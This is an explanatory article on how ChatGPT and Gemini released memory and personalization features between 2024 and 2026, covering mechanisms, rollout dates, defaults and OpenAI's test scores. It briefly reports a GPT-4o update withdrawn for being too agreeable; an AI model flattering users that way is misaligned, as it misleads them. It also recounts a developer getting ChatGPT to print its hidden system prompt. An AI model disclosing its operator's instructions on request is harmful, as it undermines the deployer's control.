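# How memory and personalization were released in ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and other AI assistants, 2024 to 2026

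## How an AI assistant remembers, and why the manner of release matters

An AI assistant is a chat program that runs on a large language model, a system that writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. The best known are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. At first, these programs kept nothing from earlier conversations, so someone who had explained their job on Monday had to explain it again on Tuesday. Between 2024 and 2026 the companies added memory, meaning features that carry information about a user from one conversation to the next. They used it for personalization, which means fitting answers to the person asking. Users on some plans and in some countries got the features later than others, and the settings changed during the rollout.

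### Why a model starts each chat from nothing

Everything a language model has learned is stored in its weights, the numbers that training sets. Each weight controls how strongly one unit of the network influences another, according to *Teaching AI to learn*, an explainer from the AI news outlet Transformer. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them until the network responds usefully to its input. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes the usual life cycle as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. After the freeze, the weights stay the same even when users praise or correct the model. The company may collect feedback and train a new version later, but that version goes through its own tests and its own launch.

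The only other information a model can use is in its context window, the text it can read while it writes an answer. The window holds the company's standing instructions, the conversation so far and any file the user has provided. Transformer puts the window of Gemini 1.5 Pro, an older Google model, at roughly two million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), or about 25 novels. But a new chat starts without the old conversation in its window, so the model can't read that conversation however large the window is. The online essay *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* likens this to anterograde amnesia, the inability to form new memories.

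The main reason not to train each user's facts into a model's weights is that new training tends to overwrite old knowledge. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting and have known about it for more than 35 years. *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, adds that facts stored in the weights are hard to update, that room for them is limited, and that changing them often means retraining. Such changes would be frequent, since ChatGPT alone has hundreds of millions of users whose preferences change over time.

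The problem with keeping every past conversation in the context window is the memory it requires. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel calculates that the working data behind the context window of Meta's Llama 3 70B grows by about 320 kilobytes with every token, so a million tokens would take about 320 gigabytes for a single conversation. He estimates that the same model retained about 0.075 bits per token from training, roughly 35 million times less. Text in the window stays detailed, whereas text from training takes so little space because almost all of the detail is lost. *AI Meets Brain* (2025), a survey of memory systems, describes another weakness of long windows called positional bias, in which a passage's position in the window affects how well the model uses it.

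That survey distinguishes memory in the weights, in the context window, and in an external store separate from the network. Assistants use the external store to remember their users.

### Four ways to carry a fact into the next chat

Software around the model stores some text about the user, or has access to it, and copies the useful part into the context window when a later chat needs it. Transformer uses the film *Memento* as a comparison, in which a man who cannot form new memories relies on notes and tattoos. The model also relies on notes, but other software often chooses which notes the model receives.

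The simplest form of memory is a list of short notes, called saved memories. When the user asks the assistant to remember something, such as an upcoming trip, or the model picks out a detail as useful, the software adds a line to the list and includes the list in the context window of later chats. OpenAI acknowledged in *Dreaming*, a June 2026 post about its memory system, that its original notes relied on strong cues, such as an explicit instruction to remember, and went stale.

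Searching past chats requires no saved note. The company already stores the conversations on its servers, so the software can find a relevant passage and add it to the model's input. The general technique, retrieval-augmented generation, dates from 2020 and is also used by assistants that search the web. A search may start when the user asks about an old conversation or when the system predicts that past chats could help with a new question. The second, automatic kind is chat-history memory, which works without the user asking for anything to be saved.

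With synthesized memory, a background process reads across many conversations, writes a profile or a set of entries about the user, and later revises what it wrote. OpenAI calls its process "dreaming". The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* describes ChatGPT's version as a prose profile with categories such as work, hobbies and travel, in place of a bulleted list of facts.

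With the user's permission, an assistant may also read connected apps outside the chats, such as email, photos or a calendar. According to Kumari's *AI memory explained*, a newspaper overview from July 2026, Google's Gemini can draw on Gmail, Google Photos, Search history and YouTube, and Apple's assistant can search messages, emails and photos.

A small example shows how much the memory mechanism matters. OpenAI uses "I'm vegetarian" to test whether memory works. A vegetarian who asks for meal ideas should get vegetarian ones. Suppose a user asks for help with a dinner party in March and mentions in passing that she is vegetarian. In May she opens a new chat and asks for a week of packed lunches without repeating that she is vegetarian.

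| Mechanism | What the system stores | Who decides | What the model reads in May |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of notes | A line such as "User is vegetarian" | The user, by asking; or the model, if the remark is a strong enough cue | The line, among her other notes |
| Search over past chats | Nothing beyond the March chat itself | Nobody in March; the search software picks a passage in May | Her remark about the dinner party, if the search finds it |
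| Synthesized profile | A sentence on her diet, next to others on her work and travels | The background process, which may correct or drop the sentence later | The profile, or the relevant part of it |
| Connected apps | Nothing new is necessary; an airline's confirmation of a vegetarian meal is already in her inbox | The user, by connecting her email; then the software, by choosing the message | The relevant text from the email |

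The mechanisms fail in different ways. A list of notes may omit a passing remark. A search for lunches may miss a chat about a dinner party. A background process could infer a lasting conviction from one tofu recipe, and an inbox may hold a meal order that she placed for her sister. If she starts eating fish in June and says so in a chat, the old note stays until someone or something changes it. A search may return both remarks and leave the model to work out which is newer. A profile is the most likely to catch up because it is designed to be revised, provided the process weighs the new remark correctly. Companies also combine the mechanisms. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, saved memories, files and connected apps, so a single fact about her diet may be in several places.

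Every mechanism in the table ends by putting text in the model's context window, as the last column shows. The same weights produce vegetarian lunch suggestions for her and ham sandwiches for her neighbour because that text differs. One practical consequence, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, is that somebody can delete a document if an assistant retrieves something harmful from it, whereas nobody knows how to reliably remove the same material from the weights.

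Chats can affect a model's weights only through training, which is easy to confuse with memory. OpenAI may use chats and remembered information from personal accounts to improve its models if the user has left a particular setting on. It does not do so by default for business, enterprise and education workspaces. Any such training shapes a model that many people share and follows the ordinary cycle of training and release, so it isn't how ChatGPT remembers what an individual user likes to eat.

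### Remembering a fact, learning on the job, and continual learning

People describe memory features with the word "learn", OpenAI included, and the word covers very different things. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a test of whether AI agents improve with experience (an agent is a model that carries out tasks with software tools), offers notation that keeps them apart. Let θ stand for the weights, s for everything the system keeps outside the weights, and e for new experience. An update U then takes the system from one stage, n, to the next:

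(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

In the lunch case e is the March conversation and s includes the list of notes or the profile. A memory feature changes s. It hands back θ exactly as it was:

Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ) = (θₙ, sₙ₊₁)

Continual learning, in Patel's sense, means that the model's weights, θ, also update from its experience in deployment. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) gives the example of a chatbot that must take in new knowledge from the internet every hour without losing what it knew before. *Continual Learning Exam* uses the term more broadly, to include changes to s, and Harrington, Saxena and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, observe that the field now largely treats the problem as one of managing context. Patel's narrower sense has the advantage of naming what memory features leave out.

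Continual learning in this sense already exists in a small part of the market. The code editor Cursor has a model that suggests edits and is updated based on which ones programmers accept. Patel notes that this requires more than 400 million requests a day, all with the same narrow objective. He knows of no system that learns different things for different users in this way. One person's chats contain too little data for current training methods.

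On-the-job learning is another separate concept. It means a lasting gain in skill from work done after deployment, whatever the mechanism. An assistant that remembers its user is vegetarian has stored a fact. After three months of planning her lunches, an assistant with on-the-job learning would also have become better at planning lunches. It would have noticed that its recipes took twice as long as it claimed, worked out why, and stopped making the mistake, even for dishes it had never suggested before.

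Patel thinks notes alone could not get an assistant that far. He imagines a student who tries the saxophone for the first time, plays badly, writes down what went wrong and passes the notes to another beginner. In his view, no amount of such notes would teach someone to play. *When Memories Get Good*, an online essay, disagrees. It proposes that the model finish each task by writing short memories, which stay in the context window, and long documentation, which it can look up. The essay uses made-up figures to estimate how long the space would last. If half of a million-token window is reserved for the current task, ten tasks a day that each leave 1,000 tokens of memories would fill the other half in 50 days. At 1,000 tokens a day in total, it would last 500 days. In the essay's scenario, a newer model has arrived by then, and it inherits the notes and compresses them. The author accepts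 that current models are poor at writing and using such notes, but expects training to fix both problems.

The sums show that there is room for the notes, but whether a model gets better by reading them has to be measured. *Continual Learning Exam* attempts this with 120 professional tasks. Each task has five levels, with later levels building on earlier ones, and an agent must pass one level to reach the next. The paper lists five kinds of knowledge that an agent could carry forward: tools and skills, earlier data, strategy, the rules of the profession, and the user's own context and preferences. Only the last resembles what consumer memory features mainly collect. All 17 systems tested had frozen weights and kept their notes and other stored state from task to task. The best, Anthropic's Claude Code running the model Opus 5, passed 47.67 percent of levels and completed all five levels in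 23.3 percent of tasks, even with feedback and a second try after each failure. These scores do not settle the dispute, because they combine what the model could already do at the start with what it learned along the way. The paper makes a related point about other tests, which is that an agent's ability to continue its work from stored state does not prove that it has become more capable.

### How a company can stage a release

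A staged release gives a feature to some people before others, or applies it to some material first. Companies can stage the release of memory in an unusual number of ways.

A company can release memory in stages by plan, for instance to subscribers before free users, or by region, with one country before the rest. OpenAI did both in June 2026, when it released its updated memory first to Plus and Pro subscribers in the United States. A company can also stage a release by account type, since a personal account, a teenager's account and a hospital's workspace carry different obligations, or by data source, letting an assistant use past chats long before it may open anyone's email. Finally, it can stage a release by how much the system does without a request. With the least automation, the user dictates each note. With more, the system searches old chats unprompted, and with the most, it maintains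 a profile in the background from whatever comes up.

A launch date alone is a poor description of a memory release, because a feature can change along one of these dimensions but not the others. For example, one subscriber may have a background profile but no email access, while a colleague abroad has only a list of notes.

Releases also differ in their defaults. An opt-in feature stays off until the user turns it on, while a feature that is on by default stays active until the user turns it off. The default therefore determines whether a feature reaches people who never open the settings menu. Defaults can differ within one product, so that chat memory starts on while each connected app needs the user's permission. They can also be set at more than one level. OpenAI says that in ChatGPT workspaces for healthcare and other regulated employers, the newer memory is off until an administrator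 makes it available, and members then choose whether to use it.

### The question

Some people fear that if AI systems already in wide use gained the ability to learn on the job, the risk from them would rise suddenly. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* suggests that learning through the weights may be closer than most people assume. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative warns that safety tests would go out of date, because a model that kept learning would no longer be the one that was tested. Others, including Patel (2025) in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, expect such abilities to arrive gradually. People who hold this view can point to memory, which companies released in small steps that the public could watch. The record of those releases may be evidence about how learning abilities arrive in AI, or it may show only how companies released one kind of product feature.

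## ChatGPT: from saved notes to automatic background memory

Before ChatGPT had memory, it had custom instructions, a box where users type facts about themselves and directions for how the assistant should answer in later chats. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), subscribers to the paid Plus plan got custom instructions on 20 July 2023, free users on 9 August, and users in the European Union and the United Kingdom on 21 August. Custom instructions contain only what the user thinks to write, and they go out of date unless the user rewrites them. Memory does some of this writing and updating for the user. OpenAI released memory in a similar order, to subscribers before free users and often later in Europe.

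### Saved memories, 2024

On 13 February 2024 OpenAI began testing memory with a small portion of its free and Plus users. Its announcement, *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024), gives everyday examples. A mother mentions that her toddler loves jellyfish, and ChatGPT later suggests a jellyfish in a party hat for the child's birthday card. A kindergarten teacher explains once that he prefers 50-minute lessons with follow-up activities, and ChatGPT plans his later lessons that way. Users could tell ChatGPT to remember something, ask what it remembered, tell it to forget something, or delete saved notes in the settings. They could also turn memory off, which implies that it was on by default for the test group.

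Within a day, outsiders could see how this worked. The software developer Willison (2024) asked ChatGPT to print its system prompt, the standing instructions that OpenAI places at the start of every conversation. He published part of it in *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*, a blog post that reuses OpenAI's title. The prompt described a tool called "bio", where a tool is somewhere other than the user's screen to which the model can send text. It instructed the model to address a message to bio and "write whatever information you want to remember", and stated that the information would appear in the model's context in future conversations.

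When the mother mentions jellyfish, the model answers her and also sends a line to bio, which adds it to her list of notes. Willison called the design "delightfully simple". A model can misreport its own prompt, but his account fits OpenAI's June 2026 explanation that ChatGPT wrote saved memories only during the conversation.

Under this design, what ChatGPT saved about users depended on which model was answering, so a new model could change it even if OpenAI left the memory feature alone. On 25 April 2025, for example, OpenAI announced an update to GPT-4o, then one of ChatGPT's models, that included a change to when it saved memories. Four days later OpenAI withdrew the update because the model had become too agreeable, but it did not link that problem to the memory change.

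In its February 2024 announcement, OpenAI said it was steering ChatGPT away from proactively remembering sensitive information, such as health details, unless the user explicitly asked it to. OpenAI published no measure of how often ChatGPT still saved such information without being asked.

OpenAI has since changed its approach to health information. In January 2026 it gave a small group of early users a separate Health space, with its own memory, where they could connect medical records. In July it opened a version to adults in the United States on every consumer plan. On 14 September it changed the default for new health connections, so that ChatGPT may use the connected data when relevant without asking each time. OpenAI explained that more than 70 percent of Health users had already chosen that setting. These changes are consistent with the 2024 intention, because people connect these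 records on purpose. But OpenAI's advice on ordinary memory has changed in emphasis since 2024. By late October 2026 it was telling users that sensitive information they share can appear in memory, and that they should review their settings or use a temporary chat if they don't want that.

Plus subscribers got saved memories on 29 April 2024, about eleven weeks after the test began, except in Europe and South Korea, where OpenAI promised them "soon". On 5 September OpenAI announced that memory was available to free users and to customers of its workplace plans, Team and Enterprise. It also described a change based on feedback from the test. The words "Memory updated" now appeared in the chat when the model saved something, and users could hover over them to open the list of memories, read the new entry as a plain sentence and delete it.

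OpenAI had said that GPTs, the custom versions of ChatGPT that users can build, would each have a separate memory. Its release notes list no such feature through October 2026. The feature may still have been released, because the notes also omit the September 2024 release to free users. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it planned to retire custom GPTs.

### Chat-history memory, 2025

In its June 2026 post, OpenAI compared saved memories to a person who takes a few notes and forgets the rest. On 10 April 2025, it had begun letting ChatGPT draw on all of a user's past conversations as well. Subscribers to Plus and the more expensive Pro plan got this first, and OpenAI promised it to workplaces and schools within weeks. ChatGPT's memory now included both the saved notes and what OpenAI called "insights ChatGPT gathers from past chats". Users could switch off either, although according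 to OpenAI's current help page, turning off saved memories also turns off the use of chat history.

Plus and Pro users outside Europe who had memory on received the upgrade automatically. If users had turned memory off, ChatGPT would not refer to their past conversations unless they opted back in.

That rule respected the choice of users who had turned memory off, but it extended other users' consent beyond what they had accepted. Users who left memory on in 2024 had accepted a list of notes that they could read line by line. In April 2025, the same choice enrolled them in a system that gathered insights from every conversation in their accounts, including conversations from before OpenAI had announced any such feature. They could ask ChatGPT what it had gathered, as OpenAI suggested, but they had no list of insights to open and correct.

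On 8 May 2025, four weeks after the first announcement, OpenAI extended the feature to Plus and Pro users in the European Union, the United Kingdom, Switzerland, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. It was off by default there, but on by default elsewhere.

Free users began to get a version on 3 June 2025 that drew only on their recent conversations. OpenAI described it as lightweight, with "short term continuity", while the paid version aimed at a longer-term understanding of the user. As before, users in the European countries on OpenAI's list were prompted to enable it, while free users elsewhere who had memory on got it automatically.

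Other parts of ChatGPT also began to use memory. From 16 April 2025, ChatGPT could use memories when writing the search queries it sends to outside search companies. In July a tutoring mode began drawing on past chats, and in November a shopping assistant did too. In February 2026 OpenAI began testing ads in the United States on the Free plan and on Go, a low-cost subscription. If ad personalization is on, past chats and memories can influence which ads a user sees, though OpenAI says advertisers never see the chats.

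OpenAI also used memory to sell subscriptions. When it launched ChatGPT Go in India in August 2025, at 399 rupees a month, it listed "longer memory" as one of the benefits. By the end of October, Go was available in 98 countries.

At the same time, OpenAI gave users ways to limit memory. From 22 August 2025, users creating a project, a folder of related chats and files, could choose project-only memory. With this setting, ChatGPT can draw on other chats in the project but not on anything outside it, and chats outside the project can't draw on anything in it. From late September, parents could turn off memory on a linked teenager's account.

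Users also had to maintain the original list of saved memories, because it could fill up. On 15 October 2025 OpenAI began managing the list automatically for Plus and Pro users, starting on the web. The system ranked memories by factors such as how recent they were and how often the user talked about the topic. It kept the highest-ranked memories "top of mind" and moved the rest to the background. Users could change a memory's ranking, restore an earlier version of the list, or turn the automation off.

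### Showing where an answer came from, early 2026

In 2025, users who received an answer that used surprising details about them could check the list of saved notes for an explanation, but they had nothing comparable to check if the details came from chat history. OpenAI addressed part of this problem on 15 January 2026. ChatGPT became better at finding specific details in past chats when Plus and Pro users asked for them, and it now listed any chat it used as a source that the user could open.

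The change of 5 May also covered answers that ChatGPT had personalized without being asked. Under such an answer, users on all consumer plans could open a list of the saved memories, past chats and custom instructions behind it, a feature OpenAI called memory sources. They could correct or delete outdated items, or mark them as not relevant. OpenAI cautioned that the list may not show every factor. This may limit how much control users have.

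On the same day, OpenAI made ChatGPT better at using context from past chats and saved memories for Plus and Pro users and, where available, from stored files and a connected Gmail account. Gmail had been available in ordinary chats since August 2025, first to Pro users and a day later to Plus users. Once a user connected it, ChatGPT consulted it when relevant without being asked. Memory sources also showed Plus and Pro users the files and emails.

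On 22 April, OpenAI introduced fast answers, a feature that responds to common factual questions without using memory or past chats.

### Dreaming, June 2026

With the release of 4 June 2026, dreaming became the main way ChatGPT forms memories. Dreaming is a background process that writes and revises a profile of the user. The model no longer has to identify remarks worth keeping during a conversation. The process can also combine remarks from different chats, such as a traveller's complaint about a stuffy hotel room in one and their question about bird photography in another, even if neither sounds like an instruction.

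OpenAI illustrates this with pairs of answers to the same question. In one, a user wants to plan a few free days in Singapore after a work trip. Without memory, ChatGPT suggests the waterfront, the food markets and a possible beach day. With memory, it builds a day around a bird park and a night safari, prefers restaurants that take reservations, and warns the user to check the hotel's air conditioning, because earlier chats had covered those preferences. In another, an underwater photographer asks what she needs for automatic flash exposure. Without memory, she gets a checklist and has to work out which parts are compatible. With memory, ChatGPT names the camera, housing and two kinds of flash she already owns, and points out that probably no single trigger will work with both. OpenAI chose these examples to show the system at its best, but they do show the kind of help it wants memory to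 provide.

Keeping a remembered fact up to date is harder than collecting it. "I'm in Singapore and need a dinner recommendation for tonight" is useful for one evening, but can become a problem if ChatGPT still relies on it after the trip. In OpenAI's example, the user is back home in California and asks for take-out that is still open. ChatGPT replies that it is about 5:19 on Sunday morning in Singapore and recommends McDonald's delivery there. With dreaming, it suggests restaurants near her home.

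The background process keeps memories current by revising the stored text. Before the trip, the memory reads "You're going to Singapore in July". Afterward, the process changes it to "You went to Singapore in July 2026". This requires the date of the event and today's date. The system also has to infer what else changes when the event ends, in this case that the user's location and time zone are those of her home again. OpenAI has not published how the process makes such judgements. If it relies on the calendar alone, it will record that a user took the trip even if she cancelled it without telling ChatGPT.

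OpenAI says that from April 2025 to June 2026, dreaming supplemented saved memories and was never good enough to work without them, but that the new version is. OpenAI now calls the saved list "legacy saved memories" on its help page. Where the option is available, users can switch back to the list and later return to the new version. Plus and Pro users also got twice as much memory capacity.

Because ChatGPT writes memories in the background, users need another way to see them, so OpenAI added a memory summary page that presents the highlights in prose. Users can type a correction, add information, or tell ChatGPT which topics to raise and when. The Decoder describes two options for individual entries, "Make a correction" and "Don't mention this again". On 12 June OpenAI added a command that deletes the memories shown on the page and turns memory off.

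ChatGPT showed a notice whenever the model wrote down a saved memory. OpenAI describes no such notice for dreaming, which runs between conversations and so has no obvious moment to show one. Willison's trick of printing the system prompt would also reveal less today. It exposes a tool that the model uses during the chat, but the instructions for a process that runs elsewhere need not be in that prompt.

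OpenAI kept changing which sources memory could use and what could be saved to it. On 13 August 2026 it released Computer History, an optional feature for Mac users on Pro and workplace plans. It records selected activity in other apps and on websites as events, not screenshots, so that ChatGPT can follow what the user was doing. It is off by default and, according to OpenAI, requires ChatGPT's memory to be on. Pro users in Europe could turn it on a week later.

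Temporary chats had neither used memory nor added to it since their release in 2024. Since 27 August, users have been able to let a temporary chat read their memories, but it still creates none. Locked chats, which followed on 20 October and require a PIN, are similar in that ChatGPT may use regular memory in them, but new messages in a locked chat don't personalize other chats.

### Who received each step

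The table gives the dates on which OpenAI announced each main step. Many releases took days or weeks to reach everyone after that.

| Step | Plus and Pro | Free | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved memories | 29 April 2024 (Plus), after a test from 13 February | 5 September 2024, after the same test | No date given |
| Chat-history memory | 10 April 2025 | 3 June 2025, in a lighter form | 8 May 2025 for paid plans and 3 June for free; opt-in for both |
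| Past chats shown as sources | 15 January 2026 | Not included | 15 January 2026, as part of a global release |
| Memory sources | 5 May 2026 | 5 May 2026 | No separate date |
| Dreaming with a memory summary | 4 June 2026, United States only | Promised within weeks; no date given | Promised within weeks; no date given |

The release notes of 30 October 2026 still don't fill the gaps in the last row. On 12 June OpenAI wrote that the update was still reaching plans and countries, and that users would see a notice in ChatGPT when it reached them. It has published no later entry saying that the release was complete. The notes therefore don't show whether, for example, a free user in France has dreaming.

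Earlier release notes also left out memory's release to free users in September 2024 and the start of chat-history memory in April 2025. OpenAI announced both in updates at the top of its February 2024 post. The release notes first mentioned chat-history memory on 8 May 2025, in an entry about its arrival in Europe.

Free users and subscribers both had a setting called "Reference chat history", but it referred to different systems. Free users got theirs less than eight weeks after subscribers, compared with just over four months for saved memories, so the dates alone suggest that the delay was shrinking. In June 2026 OpenAI said that Plus and Pro users had had dreaming for some time and that it was only now able to offer free users a version that met its quality bar, helped by a roughly fivefold cut in the computing required. Free users therefore waited almost fourteen months, if not longer,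 for the background process that subscribers had been using since April 2025. The June release was a bigger change for them than for subscribers, as Engadget's *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier* indicated.

### OpenAI's own measurements

OpenAI tested whether the system carried facts forward, followed preferences, and stayed current as time passed. To test the first, it gave the model a prompt that required a fact about the user, such as which camera she owned, and checked whether the answer used the fact correctly. The vegetarian's request for meal ideas is an example of a preference test. To test whether the model stayed current, OpenAI used prompts whose right answer depended on how much time had passed. It compared the saved memories of 2024, the 2025 combination of saved memories and "Dreaming V0", and the "Dreaming V3" of 2026.

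OpenAI presented the results in charts, and press reports gave the numbers. *ChatGPT can now remember better* (Arora, 2026) gives the 2025 and 2026 values for all three measures. The Decoder gives the 2024 values for facts and preferences. The remaining 2024 value appears only in AI Tool Briefing's *ChatGPT Memory Just Got a Major Overhaul*, a blog post that is weaker evidence than the other two sources.

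| Test | 2024: saved memories | 2025: saved memories with Dreaming V0 | 2026: Dreaming V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts | 41.5% | 67.9% | 82.8% |
| Following preferences | 31.4% | 55.3% | 71.3% |
| Time-sensitive answers | 9.4% (one blog only) | 52.2% | 75.1% |

The Decoder and Arora correctly report different increases in preferences because they cover different periods. The Decoder reports a rise from 31.4 to 71.3 percent over two years, and Arora reports a rise from 55.3 to 71.3 percent over one year.

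Measured in percentage points, the 2025 advance was larger than the 2026 one, but the two were almost the same size when measured by the share of remaining failures they removed. The table can therefore support a reading of either slowing or steady progress. Factual recall rose by 26.4 points with the first version of dreaming in 2025 and by 14.9 with V3 in 2026, while scores on preferences rose by 23.9 and then 16.0. The 2025 system removed 45 percent of the factual failures that saved memories had left, and V3 removed 46 percent of the rest. For preferences, the shares were 35 and 36 percent. If the blog's figure is right, the shares for time-sensitive answers were 47 and 48 percent.

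The numbers deserve some caution. OpenAI tested its own product and describes the tests by example, without stating in its text how many prompts it used or which model answered them. ChatGPT's models changed a great deal over the period, so if each memory system ran with the model of its own year, part of the gain could come from more capable models making better use of the same notes.

The tests also mostly measure whether ChatGPT uses a memory when it should. A system can do well on that and still mention a user's toddler when answering a question about tax. OpenAI counts instructions such as "don't bring up Stan again" among the preferences that memory should follow, so the tests may catch some unwanted mentions, but only after a user has complained about them. Even by OpenAI's figures, V3 fails a quarter of the time-sensitive prompts and more than a quarter of those about preferences.

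### A name that came fourteen months late

In April 2025 OpenAI told users that ChatGPT's memory was "more comprehensive" and could now refer to their chat history, which users might reasonably have taken to mean that it searched old conversations. In June 2026 OpenAI explained that the release had introduced the first version of dreaming. OpenAI still doesn't use that word in the ChatGPT release notes or on the memory help page, where it describes memory as upgraded or "improved".

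OpenAI also wrote in 2026 that adding dreaming to saved memories had produced a "step-function improvement", or a sudden jump, in ChatGPT's ability to personalize its answers. OpenAI was describing the system that had been running since April 2025, not the new release.

Memory therefore developed only partly in public view. People knew in April 2025 that ChatGPT could draw on their past chats, and they could try it, but OpenAI did not explain the mechanism or publish its scores until the replacement was ready. By OpenAI's own account, then, the public learned how much the capability had improved about fourteen months after the improvement happened.

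The version numbers raise a similar problem. OpenAI's post goes from V0 to V3, and neither the post nor the release notes mention a V1 or V2. AI Tool Briefing calls V3 the third major version of ChatGPT's memory, which would fit a count that starts with saved memories in 2024, but OpenAI's labels refer to versions of dreaming and start at zero. The missing versions may have been internal experiments that never reached users, or they may have run in ChatGPT between April 2025 and June 2026. OpenAI announced several memory improvements in that period, including the ranking of notes in October and better search in January, but it tied none of them to a version of dreaming.

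If V1 and V2 stayed inside the company, the memory system that subscribers in the United States used went from 67.9 to 82.8 percent on factual recall when OpenAI switched them over in June 2026. If V1 and V2 were live, subscribers got some of that gain earlier, in smaller steps that nobody announced under that name.

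## Gemini: chat memory on by default, Gmail and Photos by choice

Google gave Gemini a list of saved notes about the user almost seven months after the first ChatGPT subscribers got theirs, but it let Gemini look through old conversations two months before OpenAI did the same for ChatGPT. People had also been keeping their email, photos and calendars with Google for years, an advantage that Fortune thought rivals might struggle to match. Google let Gemini use past chats by default, but asked users before giving it access to their email and photos.

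### Notes, old chats and searches

On 19 November 2024 Google released Saved info to subscribers of Gemini Advanced, then its paid plan. Subscribers could tell Gemini to remember something during a chat or type it on a separate page, where they could also edit and delete entries. Gemini showed when it used a saved entry. The feature worked only in English at first. On 13 March 2025 Google began extending it to non-subscribers and to more than 40 languages.

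Recall of past chats came in between. *Reference past chats for more tailored help with Gemini Advanced* (Citron, 2025) announced on 13 February (the release notes say a day earlier) that subscribers could ask Gemini about something they had already discussed or have it summarize an old conversation. Gemini found the relevant chats and used them in its answer, but only when subscribers asked about them. The vegetarian who mentioned her diet while planning a dinner party could have asked Gemini what she had said about the party. But if she had asked for a week of packed lunches, the feature would not have made Gemini check that earlier chat.

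Google first used data from outside Gemini's own chats to personalize its answers in an experiment with Search history, which also began on 13 March 2025. Users had to pick "Personalization (experimental)" from the menu of models and give Gemini permission to read their past searches. For each prompt, Gemini checked whether those searches could improve the answer. Users could withdraw the permission through a link shown before they typed a prompt. Google offered the experiment in most countries, on the web first and then gradually on phones, but not to work or school accounts.

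### Personal context, August 2025

On 13 August 2025 Google introduced a setting that let Gemini use details and preferences from past conversations in new ones, without the user having to ask about old chats. The setting was part of what Google called "personal context". Google's *Gemini adds Temporary Chats and new personalization features* gives the example of a user who has chatted about a comic book and later asks for a birthday party theme unique to them. Gemini might suggest a party based on their favourite character, with themed food and a photo booth.

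The setting was on by default. Google said this was "to help Gemini give you more relevant responses" and that users could turn it off. The release began with Gemini 2.5 Pro in "select countries". Google planned to add the faster 2.5 Flash model and more countries in the following weeks.

Google released Temporary Chat the same day, more than a year after ChatGPT's version. Google doesn't use these chats to personalize later answers or to train its models, and they don't appear in the user's history. It keeps them for up to 72 hours so that Gemini can respond and Google can process any user feedback.

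Google's *Release Notes* for 13 August have an entry for Temporary Chat but none for the new memory setting. Someone who followed Gemini only through those notes would have learned how to keep a conversation out of memory, but not that Gemini now had this kind of memory.

Sources also disagree about who got the feature in 2025. 9to5Google's *Gemini app rolling out ‘Temporary Chat’ and ‘personal context’* reported at the time that it was for both free and paying users. Google's August post doesn't name any plans. But in early 2026, when Google released the setting to everyone in Canada, its *Use past chats to get more personalized responses* described the 2025 launch as being for paying subscribers. Li (2026), in *Gemini app rolling out ‘Past Chats’ personalization to free users*, agrees and reports that free users outside Europe began to get the feature on 26 February 2026. Google's later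 description is probably more reliable. If it is right, most free users waited more than six months, compared with less than eight weeks for the lighter version of ChatGPT's chat-history memory.

Gemini's chat memory reached Europe later. 9to5Google had expected the European Economic Area (the European Union plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein), Switzerland and the United Kingdom to follow "in the weeks ahead", but the British release came more than seven months later, in spring 2026. By then Google had started renaming the feature "memories" and had added a way to import memories from rival assistants. According to Google's *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK*, the setting was again on by default, and Google gave the same reason in the same words. The Decoder's *Google rolls out Gemini memory in Europe* reports the same default for Europe generally.

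Google made Europeans wait for memory and then turned it on by default, whereas OpenAI had released its version there early but as an opt-in feature. In 2025 PPC Land, a marketing trade publication, argued that Google had left Europe out because turning memory on by default would not meet European rules on consent. That is harder to believe now that Google has released the feature there with the same default, unless it made other changes that it has not described.

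Google has published less than OpenAI about what this memory consists of. The Decoder compares it with ChatGPT's and reports that Gemini's memory stores details such as a user's name, job, hobbies and location, which the model uses when they seem relevant. These details could be stored as a list, a profile or both.

### How Personal Intelligence uses Gmail and Photos

On 14 January 2026, five months after turning on chat memory by default, Google announced Personal Intelligence, which is off by default. It lets Gemini draw on Gmail, Google Photos, YouTube and Search. Gemini could already fetch information from some Google apps. For example, a user could type "@Gmail" and ask for flight details. With the new feature, Gemini itself selects which apps to search and combines what it finds.

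Woodward (2026), who runs the Gemini app at Google, illustrates this with his own minivan in *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*. While waiting in line at a tire shop, he realized he didn't know the tire size and asked Gemini. It gave him the size and suggested one set of tires for daily driving and another for all weather conditions, citing family road trips to Oklahoma that it had found in his photos. At the counter he needed his license plate number, which Gemini read from a picture. It also used Gmail to work out which version of the van he owned. Woodward was announcing his own product and would naturally choose a day when it worked, but the example shows what a search of a single app would have missed.

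According to *Building Personal Intelligence*, a Google white paper (Venkatachary, 2026), one person's emails and photos often exceed Gemini 3's context window of one million tokens by orders of magnitude. Google addresses this problem with "context packing", which selects and condenses the useful pieces before the model answers.

When a user asks for restaurants near the hotel on their next trip, Gemini first has to classify the question as personal, since general questions get a quicker answer without personal data. The model then searches recent emails for the trip, using a retrieval system Google built for this. It also searches for things the user didn't mention, such as old restaurant reservations that indicate what they like to eat. Google's system relies partly on dense retrieval, which matches passages by meaning, so it can find a booking confirmation that never contains the word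 "trip". The results go into the context window with anything useful from past chats, searches and YouTube history, and the model uses them to write its recommendations.

Venkatachary describes several ways this can go wrong. The model can develop what Google calls "tunnel vision". After learning that a user likes coffee shops, for example, it might plan them a trip to Australia that consists of coffee shops. It can mistake another person's tastes for the user's, so that a user who bought heavy metal tickets for their brother's birthday starts getting concert suggestions. It tends to treat a receipt as proof that something happened, even if the user returned the item or cancelled the booking. It may suggest an anniversary dinner with a partner the user has left. Corrections don't always last, so a user who tells Gemini that they don't usually eat steak may get a steakhouse recommendation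 a week later.

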